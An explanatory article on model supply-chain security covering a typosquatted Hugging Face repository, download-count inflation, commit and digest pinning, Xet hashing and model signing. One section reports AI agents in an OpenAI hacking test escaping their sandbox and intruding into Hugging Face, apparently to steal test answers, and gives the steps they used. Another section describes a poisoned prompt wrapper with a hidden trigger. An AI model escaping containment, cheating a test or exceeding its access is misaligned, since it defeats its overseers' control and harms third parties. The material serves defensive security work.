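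The script fetched its instructions with a function named "_verify_checksum_integrity", so a reader who skimmed the code could have mistaken the attack for a safety measure. Before fetching them, the function turned off the check of the remote server's certificate. A file check doesn't protect against an attacker who supplied it along with the files.

In this case, a request for Open-OSS/privacy-filter correctly returned the files in that repository, and their commit identifier and digests were accurate. The mistake happened earlier, when a person took the repository for OpenAI's. Hugging Face removed the imitation after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories, uploaded on 24 April under another account, that contained nearly the same script and were named after models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

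### Why download counts are weak evidence

Before its removal, the imitation had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence was the names of the 667 accounts that liked the repository. Of these, 504 combined a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits, and ten fitted neither pattern.

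The number of downloads is also easy to inflate because of how the hub counts them. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts every request for certain files, by default the small config.json. It includes requests for only a file's metadata and doesn't remove repeated downloads by the same user. Reaching 244,000 in 18 hours takes about 3.8 requests per second, which an attacker could send from a single computer without downloading any weights, unless the hub limited or filtered the requests.

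Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all files downloaded from one internet address within five minutes count as a single download. One address could therefore add at most 216 downloads in 18 hours, so an attacker would need about 1,130 addresses to reach 244,000 in that time. This would make inflating the count harder, but still possible for someone who controls many machines.

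The figures therefore can't show how many people downloaded the imitation, let alone how many ran the script. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeats HiddenLayer's numbers, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

Real popularity is also weak evidence of identity. When a publisher deletes an account, existing code still refers to its models, and whoever registers the name next receives those requests. Popularity doesn't show that a model is safe, either. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* describes a text classifier with over 655,000 downloads that a security scanner had flagged because loading it could run arbitrary code.

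A link to the repository from the publisher's own website is better evidence, because an imitator normally can't add one there. A link from the repository to the publisher's website doesn't show that the repository is genuine, since the imitation also linked to OpenAI's documentation.

### Pinning a commit

Commit pinning means requesting a model by its full commit identifier instead of a branch name. If the publisher or an intruder points "main" to a different commit, a pinned host still requests the earlier files. If the owner renames the repository, the redirect still leads to the same commit, because the history moves with the repository.

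Pinning also protects against a stranger who registers a deleted name. The stranger's repository doesn't contain the pinned commit, so the download fails. If the stranger copied the original history into the new repository, the pinned host would receive the original files.

Pinning doesn't help against an imitation. An operator who mistakes Open-OSS for OpenAI will pin a commit from Open-OSS, and the host will download the attacker's files every time. Pinning also relies on the hub to return the right files for a commit, but an operator can avoid this reliance by recording the files' digests. Each repository needs its own pin, including any that holds an adapter.

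*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects on GitHub that use pre-trained models for their core functions, and found that only 47 (12%) specified a model version. All 47 did so in the code that loads the models, although the study also checked configuration files and documentation. The share that pinned a commit may be smaller, because the study also counted tags, which a publisher can move to a different commit. Private companies may specify versions more often, and much of the code studied predates the current generation of models.

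The more recent *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* looked for other checks in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories that refer to models flagged by a security scanner. Its software extracted recurring patterns in how the code handled a model's name, and none of these patterns verified a hash or the model's origin. Some of the code had conditions before the download, but only for things like choosing which model to load or checking whether a copy was already in the cache. The method finds only common patterns, so it could have missed a few careful projects, and developers who use flagged models may be less careful than others. The paper also notes that Hugging Face recommends pinning a commit but doesn't enforce it.

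A pinned host also misses the publisher's corrections until someone updates the pin. Some evidence suggests that developers would leave pins unchanged for a long time. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects. Developers changed the models they used in 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases (14%), about a third as often as they changed software libraries. The study counted models that developers added, removed or replaced, so it doesn't directly measure how often they would update a pin. But if developers seldom revisit their choice of model, they probably seldom update its commit identifier either.

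An operator can update a pin over time. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), a study of JavaScript packages, treats the choice of when to update as a trade-off between effort and risk. A project can leave its pins alone, update them with every release or update them at intervals, such as every 30 days. If fixes arrive at random times, a 30-day schedule delays them by 15 days on average. At each update, the operator can compare the old and new files and test the model before deploying it.

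The comparison is often manageable because publishers rarely change some of the riskiest files. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* found that code files accounted for 0.69% of changes, and that only 1.58% of the 52,227 models had any change to their code. An operator can therefore realistically read every code change before moving a pin. The objection is also weaker when publishers put new releases in separate repositories, since following "main" wouldn't deliver those releases either.

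For most production hosts, a pin with scheduled updates is a better default than following "main". An unpinned host receives a publisher's corrections sooner, but also an intruder's changes. With a pin, someone still needs to watch for urgent fixes between updates. Pinning also deliberately keeps an old version and gives the operator no warning when that version becomes dangerous, a problem related to rollback attacks.

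### Verified organisations, allowlists and mirrors

Pinning can't identify the publisher, so operators need another way to choose the repository. Hugging Face labels some organisations as verified, which can help a person tell a company's real account from an imitation. The label applies to the account, not to each upload, so someone with a stolen token or write permission can still change a verified organisation's models. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, only two verified organisations had any repositories with signed commits.

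A company can also keep an internal allowlist of models that its hosts may download. This prevents an employee from deploying an imitation found on the trending page, as long as whoever approved the list identified the publishers correctly. The entries should include commit identifiers, because a name can stay approved after a stranger replaces the model, as happened with Vertex AI's list of verified models.

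To enforce an allowlist, a company also has to know what its hosts download. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows an organisation how much data each member downloaded, but not which repositories, revisions or files, so the company needs its own records, for instance from a proxy that all downloads pass through. It also has to find the references to models in its code. Yasmin and colleagues found that 58.9% of projects named their models only in source code, and Saraf and Balassiano advise searching default settings and comments as well.

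A private mirror keeps approved models on the company's own storage, so hosts no longer depend on the hub's names and can still start if the publisher deletes the repository. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and verifying the files, then mirroring them. The company still has to choose the right repository for the first copy and bring in later fixes itself.

The protection also depends on the mirror keeping a fixed copy. If the mirror fetches a model from the hub by name each time a host requests one, a stranger who takes over a model's name can send their own model to every host that requests it through the mirror. Users of a cloud catalogue face the same risk when the catalogue gets its models from Hugging Face by name, even if they have never used Hugging Face.

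## What a matching hash proves, and who supplied the hash

A host can check for itself that the hub sent the right files for a pinned commit by comparing file digests. How much a match proves depends on how hard it is to make two files with the same digest, and on where the expected digest came from.

### What a match shows

If a shard's SHA-256 digest matches the expected one, this shows that the host has the same bytes from which somebody computed the expected digest. To replace a genuine shard undetected, an attacker would need a different file with the same digest, called a second preimage. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible digests, or about 10^77, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second preimage that does much better than trying files at random.

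A matching hash doesn't show who computed the digest, who made the file or whether the file is safe to use. If a host checks a poisoned model against that model's own digest, the hashes will match and the host will accept the model.

A publisher who creates both files has an easier task. They can generate many harmless and many harmful versions and look for one of each with the same digest, a match that cryptographers call a collision. They could then let reviewers inspect the harmless version and later serve the harmful one. Finding a collision for SHA-256 takes about 2^128 attempts. Computers that tested 10^24 files per second would need about 11 million years.

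SHA-1, the older function behind Git's 40-digit identifiers, is weaker. In 2017, researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. Git has since added a check for that kind of attack, and nobody has demonstrated a second preimage for SHA-1. Still, an operator who records digests should compute SHA-256 for small files too, rather than rely on the Git hashes the hub gives for them.

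A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match, because an attack, a new release, an interrupted download or a different file format can all cause one.

### A hash tree over four chunks

A hash tree lets a program check pieces that arrive out of order, which plain SHA-256 doesn't allow. The program computes a digest for each piece, then combines the digests in groups until only one, the root, is left.

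A reader can do this by hand with a toy hash function that squares a number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The example file has four chunks: 12, 25, 31 and 44. Squaring 12 and adding 1 gives 145, which leaves a remainder of 48, so the first chunk's digest is 48. The other three digests are 44, 89 and 94.

To combine two digests, write them side by side and hash the result. The digests 48 and 44 become 4844, whose toy digest is 37. The digests 89 and 94 become 8994, which gives 51. Finally, 37 and 51 become 3751, which gives the root, 55. Now suppose someone changes the third chunk from 31 to 30:

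| Level | Original file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 12, 25, 31, 44 | 12, 25, **30**, 44 |
| Chunk digests | 48, 44, 89, 94 | 48, 44, **28**, 94 |
| Pair digests | 37, 51 | 37, **63** |
| Root | 55 | **13** |

A change to one chunk alters only one digest at each level, including the root. A host that knows only the root can therefore detect a change in any chunk.

A host can also check one chunk without the rest of the file. To check the third chunk, it needs the fourth chunk's digest (94) and the left pair's digest (37). It hashes the third chunk to get 89, combines 89 with 94 to get 51, and combines 37 with 51 to get 55. In a real file with 70,000 chunks, a tree of this shape has 17 levels above the chunks, so the host needs 17 extra digests of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes in total.

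A hash tree is only as secure as its hash function. The toy function has only 97 possible digests, so an attacker can easily find a different chunk with the same digest. For example, chunks 31 and 66 both have the digest 89, so replacing 31 with 66 leaves the root at 55.

### How Xet splits and stores a file

Hugging Face's Xet storage system uses hash trees of this kind. *XET* (Denis, 2026) describes the system and follows Hugging Face's own software and documentation. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, but it isn't an approved standard.

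When a publisher uploads a file, the client program cuts it into chunks. It reads the file byte by byte and updates a 64-bit number with each byte. When the first 16 bits of the number are all zero, the program ends the chunk. This happens by chance about once every 65,536 bytes, so a typical chunk is around 64 KiB. Every chunk is at least 8 KiB, except possibly the last one in the file, and at most 128 KiB.

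The chunk boundaries depend on nearby content because each update shifts the number by one bit, so a byte stops affecting the number after 64 more bytes. If the publisher inserts text near the start of a file, the nearby boundaries move, but later ones usually fall at the same places in the content as before. With fixed-size chunks, the insertion would change every chunk after it.

The client then computes a hash for each chunk with BLAKE3, a newer function that also produces 256-bit digests. It checks which chunks the storage system already has and packs the new ones into containers called xorbs. A xorb holds up to 64 MiB of uncompressed data, typically about 1,024 chunks. The 4.58 GB Llama shard would make about 70,000 chunks, which would fill about 70 xorbs if none were already in storage.

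Each xorb's hash is the root of a tree over its chunks. The file hash comes from a similar tree over all the file's chunks in order, with one more hashing step at the end. A node in these trees combines up to nine digests, along with the sizes of the pieces they cover.

Xet hashes chunks with one key and nodes with another, so an attacker can't disguise a list of digests as a chunk. Denis publishes both keys in the specification, so anyone can compute the correct Xet hash of any file.

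Xet hashes can confuse an operator who records them. Xet reorders the bytes of a hash for display, so in one of Denis's test cases the hash of "Hello World!" begins a29cfb08 in raw form and d8d408e6 in Xet's notation. The rules also change between drafts. *XET*, an earlier version (Denis, 2025), gives a different hash for an empty file. Uploaders also compute an ordinary SHA-256 digest of each file, which is the better one to keep because any common hashing program can check it.

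### Which checks a Xet client must make

When a client sends a file hash to the storage service, it receives a reconstruction plan, which is an ordered list of terms. Each term specifies a xorb and a range of chunks inside it. Hugging Face's *File Reconstruction* gives an example with three terms: chunks 0 to 4 from one xorb, chunks 3 to 7 from another, and chunks 9 to 11 from the first xorb again. The client decompresses these 13 chunks before joining them.

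The required checks concern sizes and formats. Denis requires a client to reject a chunk with an unknown version number or an impossible declared size. Hugging Face requires the client to compare the decompressed length of each term with the length in the plan and to reject the file if they differ.

Denis writes that clients "SHOULD verify hashes when possible", which in internet standards means the check is recommended but can be skipped for good reason. Hugging Face explains that a client can validate the whole file by hashing it, but its step-by-step download instructions don't include this check.

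Each parameter in Llama 3.3 takes two bytes whatever its value, so an attacker can change millions of parameters without changing the file's length. The altered chunks would pass every required check, but a client that recomputed the file hash would detect the change.

These documents set a minimum, but a client may check more. An operator who needs to be sure can read the client's code or separately compute the SHA-256 digest of each downloaded file, which takes minutes for a large model.

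Checking a file piece by piece, as in the four-chunk example, is often impossible with the plan alone. The plan gives the hash of each xorb but not the hashes of its chunks. If a term uses only part of a xorb, the client doesn't have the hashes of the missing chunks and can't recompute the xorb's hash. It then has to wait for the whole file and check the file hash.

Skipping the hash checks is riskier when xorbs are cached. Denis advises that cached xorbs never go stale, since the content for a given hash never changes. But a cache that doesn't check hashes can store the wrong bytes under the right hash, then keep serving them because nothing prompts it to fetch a fresh copy. Sharing chunks between files increases the risk, because one altered xorb can affect every model that uses it, though it also means that more people could notice the change if any of them check.

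### When the file and the digest come from the same server

A careful client gets the file hash from the hub, downloads the chunks from a content network and checks that they match. The check protects it against an intruder in the content network. It gives no protection against the hub, as the following argument shows:

1. Whoever controls a server can choose everything it sends.
2. Anyone can compute the digest of any file, because the hash function is public and needs no secret.
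3. The host gets both the file and the expected digest from this server, and has no other information about what they should be.
4. The host accepts any file that matches the expected digest.

An intruder who controls the server can alter the file, compute the digest of the altered version and send both. The two match, so the host accepts the file, as it would have without the check.

The argument is valid, but its first premise doesn't always hold, because a hub is rarely a single server. Hugging Face stores large files apart from their digests, so an intruder who can write only to the file storage can't change the digest to match. A host that checks the digest will then reject the altered file, even though one company supplied both.

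The third premise fails when the host has other information, such as a digest it saved last month or one its operator received from the author. A pinned commit identifier also helps, but only if the host recomputes it from the version history.

An intruder who sends everyone a false digest also risks exposure, because one user with an old copy can reveal the substitution. Sending the false digest only to chosen hosts is safer for the intruder, because those hosts can detect the substitution only by comparing their digests with somebody else's.

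Even when all four premises hold, the check can still detect accidental damage, such as a disk error or a corrupted download.

### An unchecked digest in Ollama

The server's control over the digest created a different problem in Ollama, which stores each part of a model in a file named after the digest in the manifest. In June 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz described a flaw in how Ollama did this, which is listed as CVE-2024-37032 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

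A SHA-256 digest in a manifest should consist of the hash function's name and exactly 64 hexadecimal digits. Versions of Ollama before 0.1.34 built the file's storage path from the digest field without checking the field's format. A malicious registry could put other text in the field and make Ollama write a file outside its model folder. On some installations, an attacker could use this to run their own code on the host.

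Comparing digests can't prevent this kind of attack, because the program has to decide where to write the file before it has the bytes to hash. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34 by checking the format of the digest first. Any program that names cached files after digests received from a server has to treat those digests as untrusted input, just like the files.

### Four sources for the expected digest

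A host can get the expected digest from the hub, from a mirror, from an earlier download or from the model's author. The table covers the case where the host computes the digest of the bytes it received.

| Source of the digest | What a match rules out | Who could still supply an altered model |
|---|---|---|
| The hub, at the time of the download | Damage on the way, and changes by storage or a mirror that can't alter the hub's digests | The hub or an intruder who controls it |
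| The mirror that also serves the file | Damage between the mirror and the host | The mirror, the hub and anyone who altered the file before the mirror copied it |
| An earlier download | Any change since that download | Anyone who altered the file before that download |
| The author, through a separate channel | Any change after the author computed the digest | The author, or someone who controls both the author's channel and the source of the file |

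In every case, the uploader or trainer may have put something harmful in the file before anyone computed a digest.

The source of the digest matters more than the source of the file. A company can let its hosts download a 141 GB model from an internal mirror and request the digests directly from the hub, since each digest is only 64 characters long. The mirror can then delay or withhold the model but can't alter it unnoticed. If the mirror also supplies the digests, the company loses this protection.

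An earlier download is the easiest independent source of expected digests for most operators. In digest pinning, the operator downloads the model once, tests it and lists the path, size and SHA-256 digest of every file. The list for the Llama 3.3 directory described earlier has 40 lines. Hosts then refuse any file whose digest doesn't match the list. They should also refuse unlisted files, because an attacker can add a Python file without changing the 40 listed files.

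The operator should keep the list somewhere the hub and the mirror can't write to, such as the company's own code repository, and have a second person review changes to it. If a script replaces the list with the hub's current digests whenever a check fails, the pin no longer protects anything.

Pinning can't correct a bad first download. An operator who first downloads a model after someone has altered it will pin the altered version, and every later check will succeed. Comparing digests with other organisations helps if they downloaded the model at different times or from different places. Several mirrors that all copied the hub on the same day provide little more evidence than one.

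A digest from the author avoids this problem, as long as it reaches the operator by a route the hub doesn't control. If the author posts it only in the repository's README, an intruder on the hub can edit the model file and the digest together. A digest on the author's own website is better, since an attacker would have to break into both sites. Authors can also sign their digests, so the hub can distribute the signature but can't forge it.

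### What the intruders reached at Hugging Face in July 2026

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a test at OpenAI. OpenAI says it was measuring the hacking skills of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with certain safeguards disabled, when the agents escaped their isolated test environment. Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat. The agents inferred that the hub might hold the solutions to their test and set out to steal them.

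Hugging Face published a first notice of the intrusion on 16 July and a reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The reconstruction, whose summary Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 July at 02:28 UTC and 13 July at 14:14 UTC. Fortune (2026) reports that most of these actions failed. The agents spent the first two days outside Hugging Face's systems. According to Dubach, they entered its production systems on 11 July and their access ended on 13 July.

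They entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets. They used malicious dataset configurations to make it reveal local files, including passwords and access tokens, and then to make it run their code.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that one stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights over several internal clusters, because of an old configuration error. The agents took over eleven machines, reached a private network with 181 enrolled devices, and obtained a credential that could write to the company's source code. They used that credential to open a pull request, a proposal to change the code. Dubach adds that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one object containing 136 keys.

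An intruder with this much access is close to the one described above. The published accounts don't establish whether the agents could have changed both a public model's stored contents and its digest, but they show that a host can't take the hub's security for granted.

### What Hugging Face reported about public models

In its July notice, Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the hub). It described its own container images and published packages as "verified clean".

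The finding about the company's software is stronger than the one about public models because the company had something to compare the software with. noze reports that the images and packages matched their expected digests, and that a review found no unauthorised changes to the source code. For public models, the notice reports only that the company had found no sign of a change. How much this means depends on how thoroughly the company had looked, and the notice doesn't describe a comparison of model files with earlier digests.

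The more definite summary of 27 July lists five datasets, apparently connected to the agents' test, as the only customer content the agents accessed. It reports that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. The investigators used the company's own logs and logs they recovered from a machine the agents had used as a base. Many of the messages were encrypted. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators later identified by reconstructing the agents' encryption key.

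There are good reasons to believe the company. The agents apparently wanted test solutions, and altering a language model would not have helped them get any. The company also published findings that embarrassed it. But its conclusion about models rests mostly on records from its own systems and on logs the intruders left behind. In late July, noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as missing.

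Outsiders sometimes have their own records of what the hub served at a particular time. The agents stored some of their tools and stolen files in two public repositories on the hub, and SC Media's *Dead drops in public* presents a catalogue of these repositories that a threat-monitoring service made automatically. The catalogue lists 544 objects, of which the service retrieved 510. It covers less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, and it lists the agents' own files, not public models.

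### Testing "no evidence of tampering" from outside

Anyone with digests from before the intrusion can test the company's statement for the models those digests cover. Accounts of when the intrusion began vary slightly, and Willison (2026) gives "Thursday 8th" July, although that Thursday was the 9th. A digest from June avoids this uncertainty. It could come from a company's pinned list, a university's mirror or a host's local cache.

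The tester then requests the same commit from the hub, downloads the files and computes their SHA-256 digests. Reading the digests on the hub's web pages isn't enough, because the pages would still show the original digest if an intruder altered a file in storage but left the version history alone.

Requesting the same commit also means that an ordinary update by the publisher can't have caused a mismatch. A mismatch that persists after a second download would therefore be strong evidence of tampering or serious damage.

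A match shows that the hub is now sending this tester the same bytes as before the intrusion. An intruder could still have swapped the file on 11 July and restored it on 13 July. The best evidence about those days is on the hosts that downloaded models at the time. Their operators can hash the cached files and compare them with digests from June. A host that has deleted its copy can still be useful if it logged the digest.

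For a model that its publisher first uploaded during the intrusion, no earlier download exists. The only independent baseline is the publisher's own copy.

Someone could use a publisher's stolen access token weeks after the theft to upload an altered model, which would appear as an ordinary commit. Operators who follow "main" should therefore also check changes made after 13 July, and ask the publisher about any they can't explain. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and advised users to replace their tokens as a precaution.

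Testing a small random sample of models would probably miss a small number of altered ones. If an intruder had altered 100 of the hub's 2.1 million models, a tester would need to check about 63,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It makes more sense to start with the most used models, because an attacker would gain the most from altering them and many organisations already have old copies. Each operator can begin with the models on its own hosts.

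## Signatures, and protection against outdated versions

A signed list of digests lets an operator check even a first download. The hub can store the list beside the model, and any operator who knows whose signature to expect can verify the list.

A working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025 and later turned the tool's file format into a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes a single signature that covers a model's weights, configuration, tokenizer and other files.

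### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

To sign a model, the tool goes through four steps:

1. It computes a digest of every file in the model's directory. It can also split very large files into pieces and hash each piece.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a document called a statement.
3. It signs the statement with a private key and puts the statement and signature together in a wrapper called an envelope.
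4. It adds whatever a verifier will need, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves the result, called a bundle, as a small separate file.

The model files themselves don't change, so the method works with any file format.

To verify a model, a host opens the bundle, checks that the signature comes from the expected signer and is valid for the statement, and extracts the list of digests. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

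Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older ways of signing suit models badly. If a publisher signs each file separately, someone can combine files from different releases, and every signature will still be valid. If the publisher signs one large archive, a host that needs only part of it must still download and check all of it. CoSAI points out that with a signed list of files, a host that uses only the safetensors copy of the weights can check just those files.

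The publisher has to sign a new list after every change. Hashing takes most of the work, so *Sentry* (2025), a proposal that uses the same kind of bundle, concentrates on computing the hashes of large models. Anyone who converts a signed model to another format has to sign it again, because the converted files have different digests. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this mismatch for quantised models, whose weights are rounded to save memory.

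### A three-file model, signed and checked

The toy hash function used earlier squares a number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Suppose a model has three files: config.json contains the number 12, tokenizer.json contains 25 and model.safetensors contains 31. Their digests are 48, 44 and 89. Written side by side, these make 484489, and the toy digest of that number is 95. (A real statement also includes the file names.)

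The publisher now signs the digest of the list, 95. In this toy scheme the private key is 107, so the publisher raises 95 to the power of 107 and divides by 187. The remainder, 105, is the signature. To check it, anyone can cube 105 to get 1,157,625 and divide by 187. The remainder is 95, which matches the digest.

The arithmetic comes from RSA, a long-established signature method. An attacker could work out the toy private key by factoring 187 into 11 × 17, but real RSA keys use numbers too large for anyone to factor.

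| What happened | What the host finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The signature gives 95, the list gives 95, and all three digests match | Accept |
| Someone changed the weights from 31 to 30 | The weights' digest is 28, but the list has 89 | Reject |
| Someone changed the weights and corrected the list | The list now gives 4, but the signature gives 95 | Reject |
| Someone deleted config.json | A listed file is missing | Reject |
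| Someone added a fourth file, custom.py | The file isn't on the list | Reject, unless the host checks only the listed files |
| The publisher left config.json off the list, and someone changed it | The other two digests match | Accept, if the host also skips config.json |
| An attacker changed the weights and signed a new list with another key | The signature is valid for the attacker's key | Reject, if the host requires the publisher's key |

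Red Hat tested the tool on IBM's Granite 3.2. The tool accepted the complete model but reported "Signature mismatch" after Red Hat deleted config.json.

Whether a check detects added files depends on how the host makes the comparison. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the OMS tool, the tool hashes the model's files on disk and compares the full list of hashes with the signed list, so an extra file causes a mismatch. The tool skips Git's own files by default, which is reasonable because the loading library doesn't use them. If an operator also excludes config.json to get rid of an error message, the tool no longer checks a file that the library does use.

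The last row of the table matters most in practice, because the bundle can contain the attacker's public key. The tool has defaults for signing but not for verification, since only the operator can decide whose signature to require.

### Held keys and keyless signing

A publisher can sign all its models with the same private key for years. Organisations often store such a key in a hardware device that signs data without revealing the key, and the OMS tool supports these devices. Operators need the matching public key, or a certificate that contains it.

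How an operator gets the certificate affects how reliable the signature check is. An operator following the instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* downloads the company's certificate from NGC, the catalogue that also supplies the model and the signature. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace all three. An operator can avoid this by obtaining the certificate once, comparing it with a copy from another source and keeping it for later checks.

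Sigstore, an open-source signing project, offers a method that doesn't require publishers to keep a private key. People call it keyless, although it does use a key for a short time:

1. The signer logs in with an account at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated workflow can use its own identity, such as the address of the workflow file on GitHub.
2. The signing software creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with proof of the login.
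3. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the public key to the signer's identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
4. The software signs the statement and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public transparency log.
5. The software discards the private key. The bundle keeps the certificate, the time of the log entry and a proof that the entry exists.

A host can verify the model years after the certificate has expired, because the log entry shows that the publisher signed the model while the certificate was valid.

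The operator has to specify both the signer's identity and the login provider that confirms it. For example, IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to expect Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's login service. If the operator didn't specify the provider, an attacker could look for another one that would confirm the same address.

A transparency log is a record that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove or alter existing entries without being detected. The log can make such changes detectable with a hash tree like the one described earlier, using log entries in place of chunks. Even in a log with a billion entries, proving that one of them is included takes only about 30 digests.

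The log can't stop a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them, although Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the tool's launch announcement, presents it as a way to do so. The insider can still produce a valid signature, but the log then contains public evidence of it. The company will find this evidence only if it monitors the log for its own identity. In October 2025, Sigstore advised signers to do this and was still developing a program to help them.

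| | Held key | Keyless |
|---|---|---|
| What the publisher protects | A private key, for years | A login account or an automated workflow |
| What the operator needs to know | The right public key or certificate | The right identity and login provider |
| Who else could forge a signature | Anyone who gets the private key | Anyone who takes over the account, the login provider or Fulcio |
| Public trace of misuse | None | An entry in the log |

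A company that doesn't want to publish its signing activity can run a private copy of Sigstore, but then outsiders can't check its log for suspicious entries.

Rekor also doesn't record how a model reached the host. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher uploads one signed artefact to two registries, the signatures are identical, so they don't show which registry delivered it. This helps most operators, because they can check a model from any mirror. It is a problem only for companies that require downloads from a particular registry.

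### Which publishers and hubs sign models

NVIDIA has the most extensive signing programme in these accounts. Since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to offer signatures. The catalogue marks signed models with a badge, which NVIDIA's announcement shows on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Because NVIDIA signed that copy, the signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they are identical to the ones Meta released.

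NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them. CoSAI recommends also signing them at the end of training, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication.

Kaggle's work is less advanced. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the group "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but also calls the result an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, authors upload models as usual, and the hub signs each one in the background under the uploader's Kaggle identity. This could get many models signed with no extra effort from their authors. However, Kaggle itself confirms the uploader's identity, so an intruder who controlled Kaggle could sign an altered model in any user's name.

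OpenSSF adds that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor. This holds only for users who know which account belongs to Meta, because an impostor's model would also carry a valid signature, in the impostor's name.

Red Hat published its demonstration in April 2025 on a blog about emerging technologies, with a notice that such work isn't part of its supported products unless stated otherwise. IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore but calls the feature experimental and warns that updates may break it. Version 1.1.1 of the OMS tool, from October 2025, was still labeled "Alpha".

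Nobody appears to have published a count of OMS-signed models on Hugging Face. The closest figure is the 0.21% of repositories with signed commits, but it comes from a study that predates OMS and didn't count signed models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) also measured signing on Hugging Face, as well as on two software registries and a container registry. It found that requiring signatures increased their number, dedicated tools improved their quality, and maintainers who started signing tended to continue. If this holds for models, requiring signatures on a hub would get more models signed than another appeal to publishers.

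CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At level 1, a signature links a model's exact bytes to its creator. At level 2, a chain of signatures also links the model to those it was built from. At level 3, signed records describe how the publisher made and tested the model, and an organisation's software can use them to accept or refuse models automatically. The signatures from NVIDIA and IBM are at level 1. The higher levels depend on records of a model's origin (provenance). A company that reaches level 3 will still receive models from suppliers at level 1.

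### Signatures that cover only some files

If a publisher signs the weights but not the small text files, an attacker can still carry out the template attack described at the start. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested an attack of this kind on 15 models. The attacker alters the model's metadata file and its wrapper, the code that prepares prompts and formats replies. The wrapper contains a hidden marker. When the wrapper runs, it computes one digest from the marker and a secret key and another from its own text, then compares both with values in the metadata. If both match, the wrapper changes the model's reply. In the main experiments, it added a harmless banner.

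For five of the models, the paper gives the share of cases in which the change reached the user, before any defence and with a signature that covered the weights but not the wrapper or metadata:

| Model | No defence | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.94 | 0.82 |

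A partial signature therefore leaves most of the attack intact. The signature probably didn't cause the drop, since it can't block the output of a wrapper it doesn't cover, and the paper attributes values below 1.00 to how each task displayed, processed or filtered the text.

The paper states that a signature over the whole bundle blocks the attack "by construction". This is a logical argument rather than a measurement. Any change to the wrapper changes its digest, so the files no longer match the signed list. The argument holds only if the host requires the original publisher's signature, because a malicious developer can sign the altered bundle in their own name. The wrapper must also be part of the bundle, but many companies write their own prompt code and store it elsewhere.

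The success rates make the full attack look easier than it is, because someone has to supply the secret key on the host while the wrapper runs. But an attacker could leave out the key and put a plain trigger in the wrapper. This would pass a partial signature check just as easily, but someone reading the wrapper would be more likely to notice it.

### Old files with valid signatures

When a publisher corrects a model, the signature on the previous version stays valid. Suppose a company signed a model in June and released a corrected chat template in July. In August, an intruder on a mirror could serve the June files with their June signature, and a host's checks of the digests and the signer would both pass.

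The Update Framework's *Security* lists several attacks on software updates, and three of them concern outdated files:

- In a rollback attack, the attacker sends files older than those the host has already seen.
- In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the files the host already has, so it never learns of newer ones.
- In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines files that were never together in the repository at the same time, such as July's weights and June's template.

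An OMS signature prevents a mix-and-match attack within one model because the signed list covers all the model's files. It doesn't protect a combination of separately signed parts, such as a base model and an adapter. It also doesn't prevent rollback or freeze attacks. An operator can learn a signature's age from the time in its Sigstore log entry, but a model signed two years ago may still be the latest version. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details such as a model's version number to the format. A version number alone wouldn't reveal a freeze, because a host that receives only version 3 can't detect whether version 4 exists.

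### How The Update Framework keeps hosts current

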